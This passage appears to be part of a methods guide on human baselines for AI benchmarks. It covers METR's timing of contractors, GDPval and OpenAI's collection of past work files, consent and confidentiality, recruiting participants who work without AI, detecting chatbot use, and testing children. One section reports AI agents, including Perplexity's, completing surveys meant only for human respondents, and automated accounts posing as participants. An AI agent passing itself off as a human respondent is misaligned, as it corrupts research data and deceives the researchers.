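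As tasks get longer, the difficulty of recruiting probably rises faster than the cost. An adviser can do an 8-hour task on a Saturday, but she would have to take a month off work for a 160-hour task. The right to withdraw is also harder to protect on long tasks. Someone who stops after 120 hours has done $12,000 worth of work, and the team still doesn't know how long the task takes. Weekly pay would let her leave without losing three weeks' wages, but the team would then have to budget for attempts that produce no result.

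One attempt per task would be cheaper, but each result would then depend on one person's speed and luck.

### How METR timed people

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures models in units of human working time. A model's 50% time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model has about a 50% chance of completing. Errors in the human times therefore carry over into the models' scores.

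*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks, which took people from about a second to 30 hours. It used 807 human attempts totalling 2,529 hours. METR employees made 249 of the attempts, on tiny tasks such as choosing which of four files probably contains a password. The other 558 averaged about four and a half hours each and account for almost all the hours.

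Outside contractors made these longer attempts. They worked in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity and averaged about five years of relevant experience. Most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities.

The contractors worked in the same computer environment as the models, and METR recorded their screens and audio so that reviewers could check for cheating. This recording invades privacy more than an attention check does. A microphone that runs for eight hours in someone's home may also pick up their family, so the consent form should explain who will listen to the recordings and when the team will delete them.

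Kwa and colleagues watched 50 of the recordings and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. A task timed at ten minutes might therefore contain only two and a half minutes of other work.

METR paid contractors for up to eight hours per task, with bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than others. Most attempts effectively ended by the eight-hour mark, according to the forum post *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*. HCAST is the collection that supplied 97 of the 170 tasks.

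Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that, because of the bonuses, contractors could expect to earn more by guessing quickly or giving up, then moving on to a task that suited them better. They calculated the contractors' time horizon in the same way as a model's and got only about an hour and a half. They consider this figure artificially low, so a model with a two-hour horizon has not necessarily overtaken professional programmers. METR also timed HCAST tasks from successful attempts only, which tends to make hard tasks look shorter than they are.

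For seven machine-learning research tasks, METR instead gave contractors a fixed eight hours and asked for the best result they could produce, which removed the reward for finishing early. These contractors could use AI tools, which may have raised their scores.

For 21 of the HCAST tasks, METR relied on researchers' estimates, which were based on similar tasks and less formal trial runs. According to the contributor of one such task, its figure came from a tester the contributor had to recruit, and both of them earned more if the tester reported more hours. The contributor trusts the tester but is uneasy about the incentive. METR's data also list 18 hours for the easy version of the task and 10 for the hard version, which can't both be right.

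These estimates had little effect on the trend in 2025. The contributor repeated the analysis without them and got almost the same result, possibly because models never solved most of the tasks involved, but warned that the estimates would matter more once models could solve harder tasks.

One of the paper's authors replied in the comments that METR had already spent over $150,000 on testing people, and more on task-writing bounties and infrastructure. If that covers the same 2,529 hours, METR paid about $59 an hour. At that rate, 60 attempts at month-long tasks would cost about $570,000, nearly four times the $150,000. The author also wrote that METR had made roughly the fewest tasks that would give acceptable error bars.

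Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticises METR for relying on an "exceedingly small, biased sample of their peers". The total of 2,529 hours is large for a test of experts, but HCAST supplied only 286 successful attempts at 76 tasks, or fewer than four per task on average. The group was also unusual, since most programmers did not attend a top-100 university. Faster people would make tasks look shorter, so this bias may make models look less capable.

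ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, estimated how much such errors could matter. If all the human times were wrong by an amount equal to the typical spread between people, models' time horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a ten-hour horizon could be about four hours or 23 hours. But the rate at which horizons double changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The human data are therefore better evidence of how fast models are improving than of how long a task a particular model can do.

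### Contractors against maintainers

Kwa and colleagues also compared their contractors with people who already knew the job. They took real issues from one of METR's code repositories and recorded how long the staff who maintain that code took to fix them. Contractors then tried some of the same issues, and maintainers judged the results. Times for both groups are available for four issues.

| Job | Maintainer | Contractor | Ratio | Verdict on the contractor's work |
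|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a missing-file error | 5 min | 81 min | 16.2 | Acceptable |
| Correct the weighting in a statistical procedure | 20 min | 113 min | 5.7 | Needed changes first |
| Fix one half of a two-part issue | 5 min | 69 min | 13.8 | Acceptable |
| Add simple comments to ten files | 5 min | 93 min | 18.6 | Acceptable, with small flaws |

In Kwa and colleagues' summary, contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than maintainers. The four jobs took maintainers 35 minutes in total and contractors 356, about ten times as long. The sample is tiny, and the contractor on the third job worked on a slightly different version, but the gap is so large that more data would probably not remove it.

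The contractors were qualified programmers, but they did not know this code. Some did not recognise the tools it used. Kwa and colleagues give the question "what is DVC?" as an example (DVC is a program that tracks data files). A maintainer also knows what has broken before and where to look.

The ratio does not apply directly to METR's main results, because METR designed its ordinary tasks to need little background knowledge. At that ratio, an insider would take about an hour and a half on a task listed at 16 hours, but the real difference should be smaller. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares its contractors to a new hire or a freelancer, and says its times probably overestimate how long an expert would need.

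Whether the contractor or the maintainer is the right reference human depends on the claim. The contractor's time is relevant to a company deciding whether to hire a freelancer or use a model, while the maintainer's is relevant if the company wants to know whether a model could replace the person who has looked after its code for six years. Models' results on these issues fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. For example, the models never managed the simple comments, which took a maintainer under five minutes.

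### Qualifications as a test of expertise

The same experiment shows the risk of using qualifications to decide who is an expert. When several contractors graded the same work, the correlation between their scores was 50% to 60%, compared with 88% to 91% for maintainers. The maintainers were also more than twice as fast, at three and a half minutes per submission. A team that recruited graders by years of experience alone could have chosen the less consistent group.

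Qualifications are still useful for ruling people out. Someone without a licence to give debt advice probably should not represent debt advisers. But a licence doesn't show whether an adviser has handled a case involving court letters, or has spent the last eight years managing other advisers.

The paperwork team could add a short paid trial, using a folder that is not in the benchmark. At $100 an hour, a one-hour trial for 30 applicants would cost $3,000, less than four full attempts at an 8-hour task. It would also let applicants try the work before they give up a whole day.

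If the team uses the trial to keep only the best ten of the 30 applicants, it will be comparing its model with good advisers rather than typical ones. To avoid this, it should set a pass mark in advance, low enough that an ordinary working adviser would pass, and report how many applicants failed. Those who fail should still get their $100.

A team can introduce another error by giving its hardest tasks to its strongest people, who will finish them faster than everyone else would have. ErnestScribbler points out that this could affect even the rate at which METR's time horizons double, and has asked METR for the data needed to check. Random assignment would avoid the problem but waste money on people who cannot do their tasks. A compromise is to assign tasks at random within each speciality.

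### The 16-hour ceiling

By early 2026, most of the tasks for which METR had human data had become too easy for the best models. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) explained that most of the tasks behind the original measurements had taken contractors eight hours or less, and that the best models could do almost all of even an expanded collection. In March, METR (2026) counted about 230 tasks in the expanded collection, none longer than 30 hours.

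METR's human data were also weakest for the longest tasks. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, wrote that completion times for long tasks were more often guessed than measured. She gave Claude Opus 4.6 a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Understanding AI quoted David Rein, another METR researcher, as saying, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

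On 8 May 2026, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Better models exposed the problem, but the cost of human testing partly caused it. To fix it, METR would have needed many more tasks lasting several days, and people willing to spend that long on each.

METR published newer results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). These results add more open-ended tasks and tasks "estimated to take humans far longer" than the original ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

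The 16-hour warning therefore applies to the older tasks, and models have moved well past 16 hours. But it matters whether a human baseline is estimated or measured. Three attempts at a 40-hour task would cost about $7,100 at METR's earlier rate, before allowing for failures, so evaluators have a strong incentive to estimate the time instead. An estimate may be quite good, especially from someone who has done similar work, but using one means comparing the model with a researcher's opinion of how long the task would take people, rather than with people who did it.

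The new results also include work that a computer can't score. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. Judging the work takes experts much less time than doing it, but the standard is METR's own, and other evaluators might have found some of the designs useful.

### Finished work as the baseline

Another way to avoid paying someone for a month is to use work that professionals have already done. OpenAI's GDPval evaluation, launched in September 2025, compares finished work from 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote tasks based on their own jobs and supplied a human result for each. Other professionals from the same occupation then compared it with a model's result without knowing which was which. The model's score depends on how often they preferred its result or rated the two equal.

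This kind of comparison suits work such as a legal memo or a sales presentation, where there is no answer key and quality matters more than speed. But the human baseline for each task is a single document by the person who wrote the task. That person knows exactly what the request meant, which the model has to work out. *AppSci-Bench* barred task writers from its human group to avoid this kind of advantage.

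In January 2026, WIRED's *OpenAI Is Asking Contractors to Upload Work From Past Jobs* used records from OpenAI and Handshake AI, a training data company, to describe a larger project in which contractors uploaded real assignments from current or previous workplaces. The assignments appeared to be intended as a human baseline for comparison with OpenAI's models.

Hills reports in *OpenAI Asks Contractors to Upload Real Past Work Samples* that each upload paired the original request, such as a manager's or client's instructions, with the work the contractor produced in response. According to Storyboard18, OpenAI asked for actual files, such as Word documents, PDFs, presentations, spreadsheets and code repositories, not summaries of them.

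OpenAI told contractors to remove proprietary and personal information before uploading anything. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Asks Contractors to Upload Real-World Work to Train Next-Gen AI Agents* reports that the company also provided a tool for this called "Superstar Scrubbing". Contractors still had to decide for themselves what was confidential.

Existing files are attractive because, under the cost formula, repeating a month-long project at $100 an hour would cost $16,000. They also come from real jobs, with managers' requests and deadlines that a benchmark writer would struggle to invent convincingly.

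### Who can consent to the use of a work file?

Suppose an accountant uploads a cash-flow forecast that she made for a bakery while working at an accounting firm. She can agree to take part in the study and to let OpenAI judge her work. But she probably can't agree to give away the spreadsheet, because under a typical employment contract it belongs to the firm. The firm can't release it without the bakery's permission either, since it owes the bakery confidentiality. And if the spreadsheet shows an employee's sick pay, the bakery's owner can't consent on that employee's behalf.

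The accountant's consent form therefore does not cover the baker or her employee, who are also affected and have had no chance to refuse. If the file identifies either of them, that person also fits the Common Rule's definition of a human subject, though the rule probably does not bind OpenAI here.

Removing names helps, and good anonymisation could make the baker's and the employee's consent unnecessary, but it is hard to do well. Even without names, the forecast may contain details that identify the bakery, such as its four ovens, its loan from the council and the fact that it is the only bakery in a small town. The accountant also has to recognise trade secrets that a search for names would miss, such as the price the bakery pays for flour. She is not trained in confidentiality law, and if her pay depends on the number of files she uploads, she has a reason to decide that a doubtful file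 contains nothing confidential.

*OpenAI is reportedly asking contractors to upload real work from past jobs* (2026) quotes an intellectual property lawyer who said that OpenAI was "putting itself at great risk" with this approach. The contractor may have more to lose, because a former employer could sue her or report her to her professional body, and she doesn't have OpenAI's lawyers. A team that wants such files should at least warn contractors of these risks in plain language, and should not make them promise to cover its losses if a file turns out to be confidential.

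The review should happen before the file leaves the firm. OpenAI's own staff would have to read the file to check it, which would already expose the strictest secrets. A benchmark team could ask the firm for written permission, and the firm could ask the bakery. Many would refuse or never reply, but the purpose of asking is to give them the chance to refuse.

The employer's permission, like a participant's consent form, should treat evaluation and training as separate uses. WIRED described the files as material for evaluation, while Outlook Business and Storyboard18 wrote about training. A firm has its own reason to refuse training, since its clients might use the improved model instead of hiring the firm.

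The safest alternative is to recreate the task with invented details. An accountant could make a new forecast for a fictional bakery with plausible problems, without using anyone else's confidential information. At $100 an hour, eight hours of this work would cost $800, which seems reasonable for avoiding the consent problem. Recreating a month-long project would cost $16,000, which eliminates the saving from reusing existing work. Published reports and open-source code are cheaper, but a model may have been trained on them.

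Asking people to upload past work also affects who ends up in the comparison group. A lawyer who takes client confidentiality seriously will refuse, and a contractor who kept no files when she left her job will have nothing to upload. The people who remain may be good at their work, but a team can't assume they are typical. The most confidential kinds of work will also be missing or heavily edited.

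Editing also makes the comparison less realistic. If the accountant deletes the emails in which the baker explained why she was worried, the model and the graders get a tidier problem than the one the accountant solved. This kind of background knowledge is part of why METR's maintainers were far faster than its contractors.

A finished file also reveals little about who did the work or how long it took. A manager may have rewritten half of it, and the person who made it may remember a three-week job as a two-week one. If the file dates from the last few years, a chatbot may have written part of it.

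## Finding people who will work without AI

Even when researchers watch people do new work, they can't be sure who or what did it. A human baseline usually means people working unaided, but many of the people a team can recruit now use AI regularly. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 63% of 2,500 people surveyed on Prolific said they used ChatGPT at least weekly. Some people will refuse to join a study that makes them give up AI, and others will agree and then use it anyway.

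"Unaided" also needs a definition. In its first study of software developers, METR banned all generative AI, including code completion based on language models, but allowed search engines, even though some of them use AI. The paperwork team would have to decide whether people may read the AI summary above a page of search results. It would also need a rule for a participant with dyslexia whose phone reads letters to her. It seems fine to allow software that only reads a letter aloud, but not software that explains it, because understanding the letter is part of the test.

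### Developers who did not want to stop

In early 2025, METR asked 16 experienced developers to list tasks from open-source projects they already worked on, then randomly chose whether they could use AI on each of 246 tasks. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reported that tasks took 19% longer with AI allowed. The developers believed afterwards that AI had reduced their time by 20%. METR paid $150 an hour, so the roughly 490 hours of work cost about $74,000.

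METR began a second study in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first study, and more than 800 tasks. This time it paid $50 an hour. By February 2026 it had decided that the results were unreliable (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026, *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*).

| Developers | Change in task time with AI allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
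| First study | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second study, returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second study, new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both intervals from the second study include zero effect. METR still thinks AI probably saved these developers more time than the estimates suggest, because the people and tasks most likely to benefit were missing (METR, 2026). More developers than before declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% told METR they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it.

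For example, suppose a developer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI would halve the time on five of them and make no difference to the rest, saving 25% overall. If she withholds three of the five tasks where AI helps, the remaining seven take seven hours without AI and six with it, so the measured saving falls to 14%.

Random assignment can't correct for which tasks developers choose to submit, because they choose before the tasks are assigned. Some developers also dropped tasks after learning they would have to do them without AI, and one finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without it. Developers who ran several AI agents at once had trouble saying how long a task had taken, since they worked on something else while they waited. These timing errors could make the estimate too high or too low.

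The size of the bias is guesswork. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and found a speedup of 6% overall and 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour. TFD then estimated a speedup of about 20% by assuming that half the tasks and developers were missing and that they resembled the ones that gained most. TFD chose assumptions that favoured a large effect, but the missing developers could still have gained more than anyone in the sample.

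Lower pay probably kept some people away too. METR attributes most of the reluctance to rising expectations of AI, based on interviews and surveys, but it cut the pay while the tools were improving. It could have separated the two effects by offering a random half of the developers the old rate. More money might also be fair compensation for an unpleasant task. One developer likened working without AI to "trying to get across the city walking" after getting used to Uber.

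METR listed six ways forward. Three of them would keep an unaided group:

- Run shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, so that more people follow the rules.
- Give everyone a fixed task, with or without AI, so that nobody can hold back the tasks they dislike.
- Assign each developer to one condition for the whole study. This reduces the withholding of tasks, but more developers may refuse to take part, and the study would need more people to detect the same effect.

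The others were to observe how developers use AI in their ordinary work, to give them questionnaires about it, and to keep testing AI agents working alone. Questionnaires are cheap to run. In one that METR published in May 2026, 349 technical workers reported that AI had raised the value of their work by a median of 1.4 to 2 times. But the developers in the first study had been wrong even about whether AI sped them up, so questionnaires are a poor substitute for timing people.

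*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (METR, 2026) describes a November experiment that had no unaided group. Participants had eight hours to make a model-training script run faster, using one of two Anthropic models assigned at random. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight hours with Opus 4.6, a speedup of 1.8 times. Nobody had to give up AI, but the result measures only the gain from one model to the next. Measuring the total gain over working without AI would still require people to do the task unaided.

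### What carries over to comparisons with models

METR's developer studies compared people who could use AI with people who could not. They did not test a model working alone, so an 18% saving in a developer's time is not evidence that the model could do 18% of her job, or any of it, without her.

The same recruitment problems affect human baselines, because researchers recruit them in the same way as the unaided half of such a study. Suppose a model working alone could complete only the five tasks on which AI helps the developer in the example. It would score 50% on her full list but 29% on the seven tasks she was willing to submit. Letting people choose their tasks can therefore make a model look worse than it is.

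In most benchmarks, the researchers choose the questions, so participants can't withhold tasks in this way. But people can still decline the whole study or quit partway through, and it is hard to know how those who do would have scored. Heavy AI users may be unusually capable or unusually out of practice.

Lack of practice could also affect the people who stay. The forum post *cyborg evals* argues that engineers who work without AI today are slower than engineers were before language models existed. In its invented example, a task that took eight hours in 2024 now takes 20. METR's time-horizon measure would count that as a 20-hour task, so a model that completed it would look more capable without having improved. The effect on real tasks may be much smaller, but the possibility is a good reason to record when people were tested and how often they normally use AI.

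### How many online participants use AI

Early estimates of AI use were high. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, cite an estimate by Veselovsky and colleagues that 33% to 46% of MTurk workers used AI to summarise a text. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) reported signs of AI in up to 45% of submissions to one laboratory. These figures came from particular tasks, and people would be especially tempted to use a chatbot to summarise text.

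Sehgal and colleagues have much better data. They asked 408 weekly ChatGPT users for their chat histories and Prolific records, then matched the two by time. The records covered 712,930 submissions from December 2022 to February 2026. ChatGPT had contributed to an answer in only 1% of them, and that share did not detectably rise over the period. Still, 68% of the people had used it for at least one submission, and 21 of the 408 accounted for 64% of the affected submissions.

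The true rate could be higher or lower than the estimate. Choosing weekly ChatGPT users probably raises the estimate, while leaving out other chatbots, which about three quarters of these people also used, lowers it. AI use is a particular worry for human baselines because it was more common in longer and better-paid studies, and benchmark sessions are often both. About half the affected submissions involved knowledge, reading comprehension or reasoning, which many benchmarks test.

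Chatbot answers raise the human average more when the chatbot is further ahead of the people. Suppose unaided people score 80% on the paperwork test and a chatbot scores 95%. If 1% of the answers come from the chatbot, the human average rises by 0.15 points, which hardly matters. If 10% do, it rises by 1.5 points, more than the standard error of the team's best design. On a hard test where unaided people score 20% and the chatbot still scores 95%, the same 10% would add 7.5 points. The model being evaluated would then be compared partly with another model's answers, or with its own.

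AI use can differ greatly between recruitment platforms. In summer 2025, Xu and Malkin ran the same five-minute survey on Prolific and MTurk. They suspected 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on MTurk of using AI, based on copying patterns and participants' own reports. Each group had about 50 people, so the percentages are imprecise, but the gap is too large for the small samples to explain.

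Fully automated accounts are a separate problem because there is no person to measure. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, a 2026 study of 5,200 respondents on ten platforms, detected them in 11% to 16% of MTurk responses and at most 1% elsewhere. Most looked like conventional scripts rather than AI agents. Careless human respondents damaged data quality several times more than agents or chatbot help did.

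Prolific funded that study and built the detector it used. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, the political scientist Sean Westwood objected that outsiders could not check the detector. The objection is fair, but the study's finding about MTurk agrees with Xu and Malkin's.

### What the countermeasures cost

Asking people not to use AI takes almost no effort. When Xu and Malkin did this with Prolific participants, suspected use fell from four people in 50 to none, though this could be chance. A request works better with a reason, such as "we want to know how people manage without AI, and your mistakes are useful to us". A team that hides the AI comparison from its participants, as ARC Prize did, can't easily give that reason.

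The request may also stop some AI agents. In Xu and Malkin's tests in February 2026, Anthropic's Claude refused all 30 attempts at the version that asked for human answers, while Perplexity's agent completed seven of 30. Asking people afterwards whether they used AI is also easy, but all 150 Prolific participants said no, including the five suspected of using it.

Blocking copy and paste is more intrusive, and it backfired on MTurk. Xu and Malkin estimated that at least 27.5% of participants still used AI, and 29.4% gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" to a question about data policies. A block doesn't help with multiple-choice questions, since a participant can read the chatbot's answer and click on it. It may also hinder people who rely on other software to write.

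Researchers can instead log keystrokes and pasting without blocking anything. This is easy and can reveal text copied from a chatbot, but it also records text that people typed and then deleted. Xu and Malkin told participants exactly what they would record, which seems the least researchers should do.

Software that judges the finished text should be used with care. Prolific's *Authenticity checks* reports a false-positive rate of 0.6% for its check on AI-written answers. Suppose 1,000 people take a test, ten use AI, and the check catches all ten. It will also flag about six of the 990 honest people, so more than a third of those flagged will be innocent. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (Wang, Mamaev and Leckie, 2026) found that the performance of existing detectors fell towards chance when the AI imitated a particular person throughout a survey, though combining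 several behavioural clues helped.

Some researchers penalize participants on weaker evidence. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 44 researchers who had noticed AI-written answers. The most common signs were an AI-like style and unusually fast completion. About 39% of these researchers had rejected submissions and 16% had withheld payment. But in Xu and Malkin's study, the suspected AI users typically took longer than everyone else, about ten minutes compared with six, though the difference could be due to chance.

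Sehgal and colleagues confirmed 60 submissions in which people had used AI against explicit instructions and which a researcher had then approved or rejected. The participants were paid for all 60. For a human baseline, it is probably best to pay people who are only suspected of using AI and to treat their answers like any other exclusions.

Identity checks deal with automated accounts, but a real person with a chatbot open in another window will pass them. The checks also inconvenience other participants. Prolific asks participants for a live video selfie without warning and gives them an hour to provide it. Those who fail face suspension, and those who miss the deadline have to repeat the joining process. Someone at work or looking after a child may well miss it, which would shift the pool further towards people who are always online.

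Screen recording would catch that window, but not a phone beside the keyboard. It may also capture private messages, and people who know they could be watched may concentrate harder than usual. METR used recordings to check that its developers followed the rules. For the paperwork team, 100 sessions of 75 minutes would produce 125 hours of video. Paying someone £15 an hour to watch it all would cost £1,875, as much as paying the participants. Watching a random tenth would cost under £190 and might deter people from using AI nearly as well, if the team told them about the checks. Xu and Malkin also suggest locked-down browsers like those used for exams, though many people will reasonably refuse to install one on their own computer for a single study.

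The most reliable option is to test people in a supervised room with their phones put away. At ARC Prize's base rate of about $130 a person, 100 participants would cost $13,000 before the room and staff. This would also exclude anyone who could not travel there. A compromise is to test most people online and 20 in a room on the same questions. If the online group does much better, some of them may have used chatbots, though the two groups may also differ in age or schooling.

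Measuring secret AI use raises a problem of consent. The people in Sehgal and colleagues' study had donated their chat histories for earlier research. The later consent form, which an ethics board approved, said that researchers might "use a coded identifier to connect your responses to prior research records", but it did not specifically mention the chat histories. Participants may not have realised that they were providing evidence that they had broken other studies' rules. A more explicit form would have been fairer to them, but it might also have driven away the heaviest AI users.

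### Should the comparison group have AI?

Suppose a debt charity wants to know whether a model could write repayment plans without an adviser. If the charity's advisers already use AI, the realistic alternative to the model is an adviser who uses AI. A model that beats unaided advisers might still do worse than the charity's current staff.

There are still good reasons to test people without AI. Comparing a model's abilities with people's requires answers that people produced themselves. So does estimating how much AI helps people, including in tests of whether a model makes dangerous work easier. Unaided scores also stay current longer than AI-assisted scores, which go out of date whenever the tools improve.

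An AI-assisted group can also be uninformative if people paste every question into the model under test and copy its replies, because their score will then be the model's score. The team therefore needs to report which tools people had, when they had them, how much practice they got, and ideally how often they changed the AI's answer.

One way to avoid recruiting people to work without AI is to estimate how long they would take. The forum post *we need to get serious about uplift studies* proposes timing people who use the latest AI and comparing their times with such an estimate. It puts the cost at roughly $10,000 per new model, for 50 tasks of about an hour each. That is cheap, but any error in the estimate carries over to the measured speedup. The post gives the example of a simple program that would take 80 hours unaided, which is a guess. If the real figure were 40, the measured speedup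 would be double the true one.

It is better to recruit one group that works without AI and another that works with it, and to report their scores separately. Suppose unaided people score 80% on the paperwork test, people with AI score 91%, and the model scores 88%. The model does better than unaided people but worse than people with AI. If half the participants had secretly used AI, the team would have reported a human average of about 85.5%, which matches neither group's score.

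Testing two groups need not cost twice as much as testing one. If the paperwork team split its 100 participants in half and each half still shared all 500 questions, the error due to people and noise would grow, but the error due to questions would stay the same. The standard error for each group would be about 1.6 points, compared with 1.3 for all 100 participants, assuming scores vary as much in both groups. The team should assign people at random and tell them before they accept that they may have to work without AI. It should also count how many people leave each group. If 12 people quit the unaided half and two quit the other, some of the gap between the groups' scores may be due to differences in who stayed.

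## Children as the comparison group

Unlike adults, children need a parent's agreement as well as their own to take a test. They also can't join the platforms where researchers find most of their adult participants, and they tire sooner. Several recent benchmarks still compare models with children, and some have an age in the title.

### Why researchers test children

Some of these benchmarks test whether a model can do what a child of a given age can do. *KidVis* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used ten kinds of visual task, such as reading a clock or tracing a path through tangled lines. Children aged 6 to 7 averaged 95.32 out of 100, and the best model, GPT-5, scored 67.33. *BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) found that most leading models did worse than the average 3-year-old on a short set of picture puzzles. *Easy for Children, Hard for AI* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026),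 which introduced the ChildBench benchmark, reports a score of 96% for 5-year-olds. All three papers tested models from 2025 or earlier, so the gaps may be much smaller now.

To show that a model reasons like a child, researchers have to compare the model's mistakes with children's, because a model and a child can both score 60% while failing different questions. *LEVANTE-bench* (Tan, Cardinal and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison using data from 1,547 children. On mathematics and sentence understanding, the smallest models made mistakes like those of lower-ability children, who were often younger, while larger models were closer to higher-ability children.

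Other researchers study how much experience a learner needs. Temple University describes a 2025 study in which children aged 3 to 5 identified objects in images shown for a tenth of a second. The children outperformed the best computer vision models, except those trained on more visual experience than a person could ever have.

Testing children is also better than guessing what they can do. *DEVBENCH* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2024) reviewed earlier benchmarks inspired by child development and found that several had no data from children. The designers of those benchmarks had assumed that children would do well.

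### Permission, assent and risk

Suppose the paperwork team wants to claim that its model reads a bus timetable as well as a 9-year-old. The team picks 20 of its easiest timetable questions and starts looking for 9-year-olds to answer them.

A parent must give permission before each child takes part. The parent needs the same information an adult participant would get, including that the results will be compared with an AI's. Parents will probably also want to know who will be in the room, what happens if the child gets upset, and who will see the score.

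The child then has to give her own assent, which under the American rules means actually agreeing, not merely failing to object. An ethics board decides whether children of a given age are capable of it. The team might tell a 9-year-old that it wants to know how children read timetables, that it will compare her answers with a computer's, that this isn't a school test, and that she can stop whenever she likes. A 3-year-old won't follow most of that, so the researcher mainly has to notice whether she wants to come and to carry on. If a child capable of assent refuses, her mother's permission isn't enough to include her in a study like this one.

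HHS, the US health department, has extra rules for research with children that it conducts or funds, and many universities apply them more widely. They sort studies into four categories:

| Category | What has to be true | Permission normally needed |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal risk | The risk is no greater than in daily life or routine examinations and tests | One parent |
| Greater risk, with a possible direct benefit to the child | The benefit justifies the risk and is at least as good as the alternatives | One parent |
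| Slightly more than minimal risk, with no direct benefit | The study is likely to yield vital knowledge about the child's own disorder or condition | Both parents |
| Anything else | The study addresses a serious problem for children's health or welfare, and HHS approves it after consulting experts and the public | Both parents |

An AI benchmark gives the child no direct benefit and seldom concerns a disorder, so in practice it has to fit the first category. Timetables and picture puzzles easily fit. But a team that has tested adults on recognising violent images could not simply repeat the test with children, even if the parents agreed.

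Some studies of children are exempt from these rules. The exemption for educational tests still applies to them, subject to its privacy conditions, but those for surveys, interviews and puzzle-like interventions do not. The paperwork team might qualify if it gave children only the timetable test and recorded no names. It would lose the exemption if it also interviewed them about how they use chatbots at home.

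The EU's General Data Protection Regulation and its British counterpart give children's data particular protection and require any explanation addressed to children to be in language they can understand. If an online service relies on children's own consent, they must be at least 16, although countries may set a lower age, down to 13. The Netherlands kept 16 and Britain chose 13. For children below their country's age limit, a parent must authorise the consent.

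These age limits apply to online services offered directly to children, so they do not mean that a 13-year-old in Britain can join a school study without her parents' permission. Universities often rely on a legal ground other than consent, such as research in the public interest, but still seek parents' permission for ethical reasons. The simplest protection is to collect very little. The paperwork team needs each child's answers and her age in years and months, but probably not her name. Asking whether she has dyslexia would probably count as collecting health data, which needs a stronger justification.

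### Schools, safeguarding and payment

Researchers can find many children of the right age at one school, but the head teacher has to spare the time and a room, and her agreement does not replace the parents'. Chen and colleagues report obtaining permission from the school authorities and parents, and voluntary assent from the children.

Assent is harder to protect in a classroom. If a teacher announces that everyone will do some puzzles, few 6-year-olds will ask to be excused. The team should have a different activity ready so that a child who says no isn't left sitting alone.

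Researchers may need a background check before they test children. In England and Wales, schools may ask visiting researchers for a check by the Disclosure and Barring Service, which searches criminal records and, for some roles, a list of people barred from working with children. The Netherlands has a certificate of conduct, and American requirements vary by state and school district. These checks can take weeks. They only cover what is on record, so the team should also test children where another adult can see them. The team should agree in advance whom to tell if a child says something worrying. It can't promise a child complete confidentiality, because it may have to pass on a report of abuse.

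The test itself can cause harm too. *Adapting AI to the Moment* (2026), a study of how parents use AI while talking with their children, had 21 parent-child pairs discuss difficult topics such as criticism from a teacher. The researchers monitored the AI system's output remotely to keep harmful content from reaching the families, and supervised the children next door during parts of the session. A timetable test needs much lighter precautions, but a child who gets ten questions wrong in a row may still go home thinking she is stupid. Mixing in some easy questions and not announcing scores would help.

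In studies with children, unlike those with adults, the parent may get the money while the child does the work. *Adapting AI to the Moment* paid each pair $20 for a two-hour session, which is too little to put much pressure on most families. A fee of $200 might lead a parent to talk a reluctant child into staying. It seems best to cover the parent's travel and give the child a small present such as a book, and to provide both even if the child stops after two questions. A bonus for correct answers would give parents a reason to help their children answer. The team also should not pay a school for each signed form, since that could give the school a reason to press parents to sign.

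A child who gets a book no matter how she performs may not try as hard as an adult who earns a bonus for correct answers.

### Where the children come from

Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk accept only adults. For *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can?*, a 2024 University of Amsterdam study, Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues recruited 68 adults from the Netherlands and neighbouring countries on Prolific. To test children, they had to take tablets to a local school and explain the task in person.

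Researchers without access to a school can recruit through a laboratory, a panel of families who have agreed to hear about studies, or people they know. *Young children's anthropomorphism of an AI chatbot* (2025) recruited 23 families from a university department's participant pool. The researchers could phone these families, but all the children were white. *MANBench* (2025), a benchmark of questions that combine text and images, recruited its 575 participants mainly through social media and the researchers' personal networks. Some were minors, who took part under a guardian's supervision.

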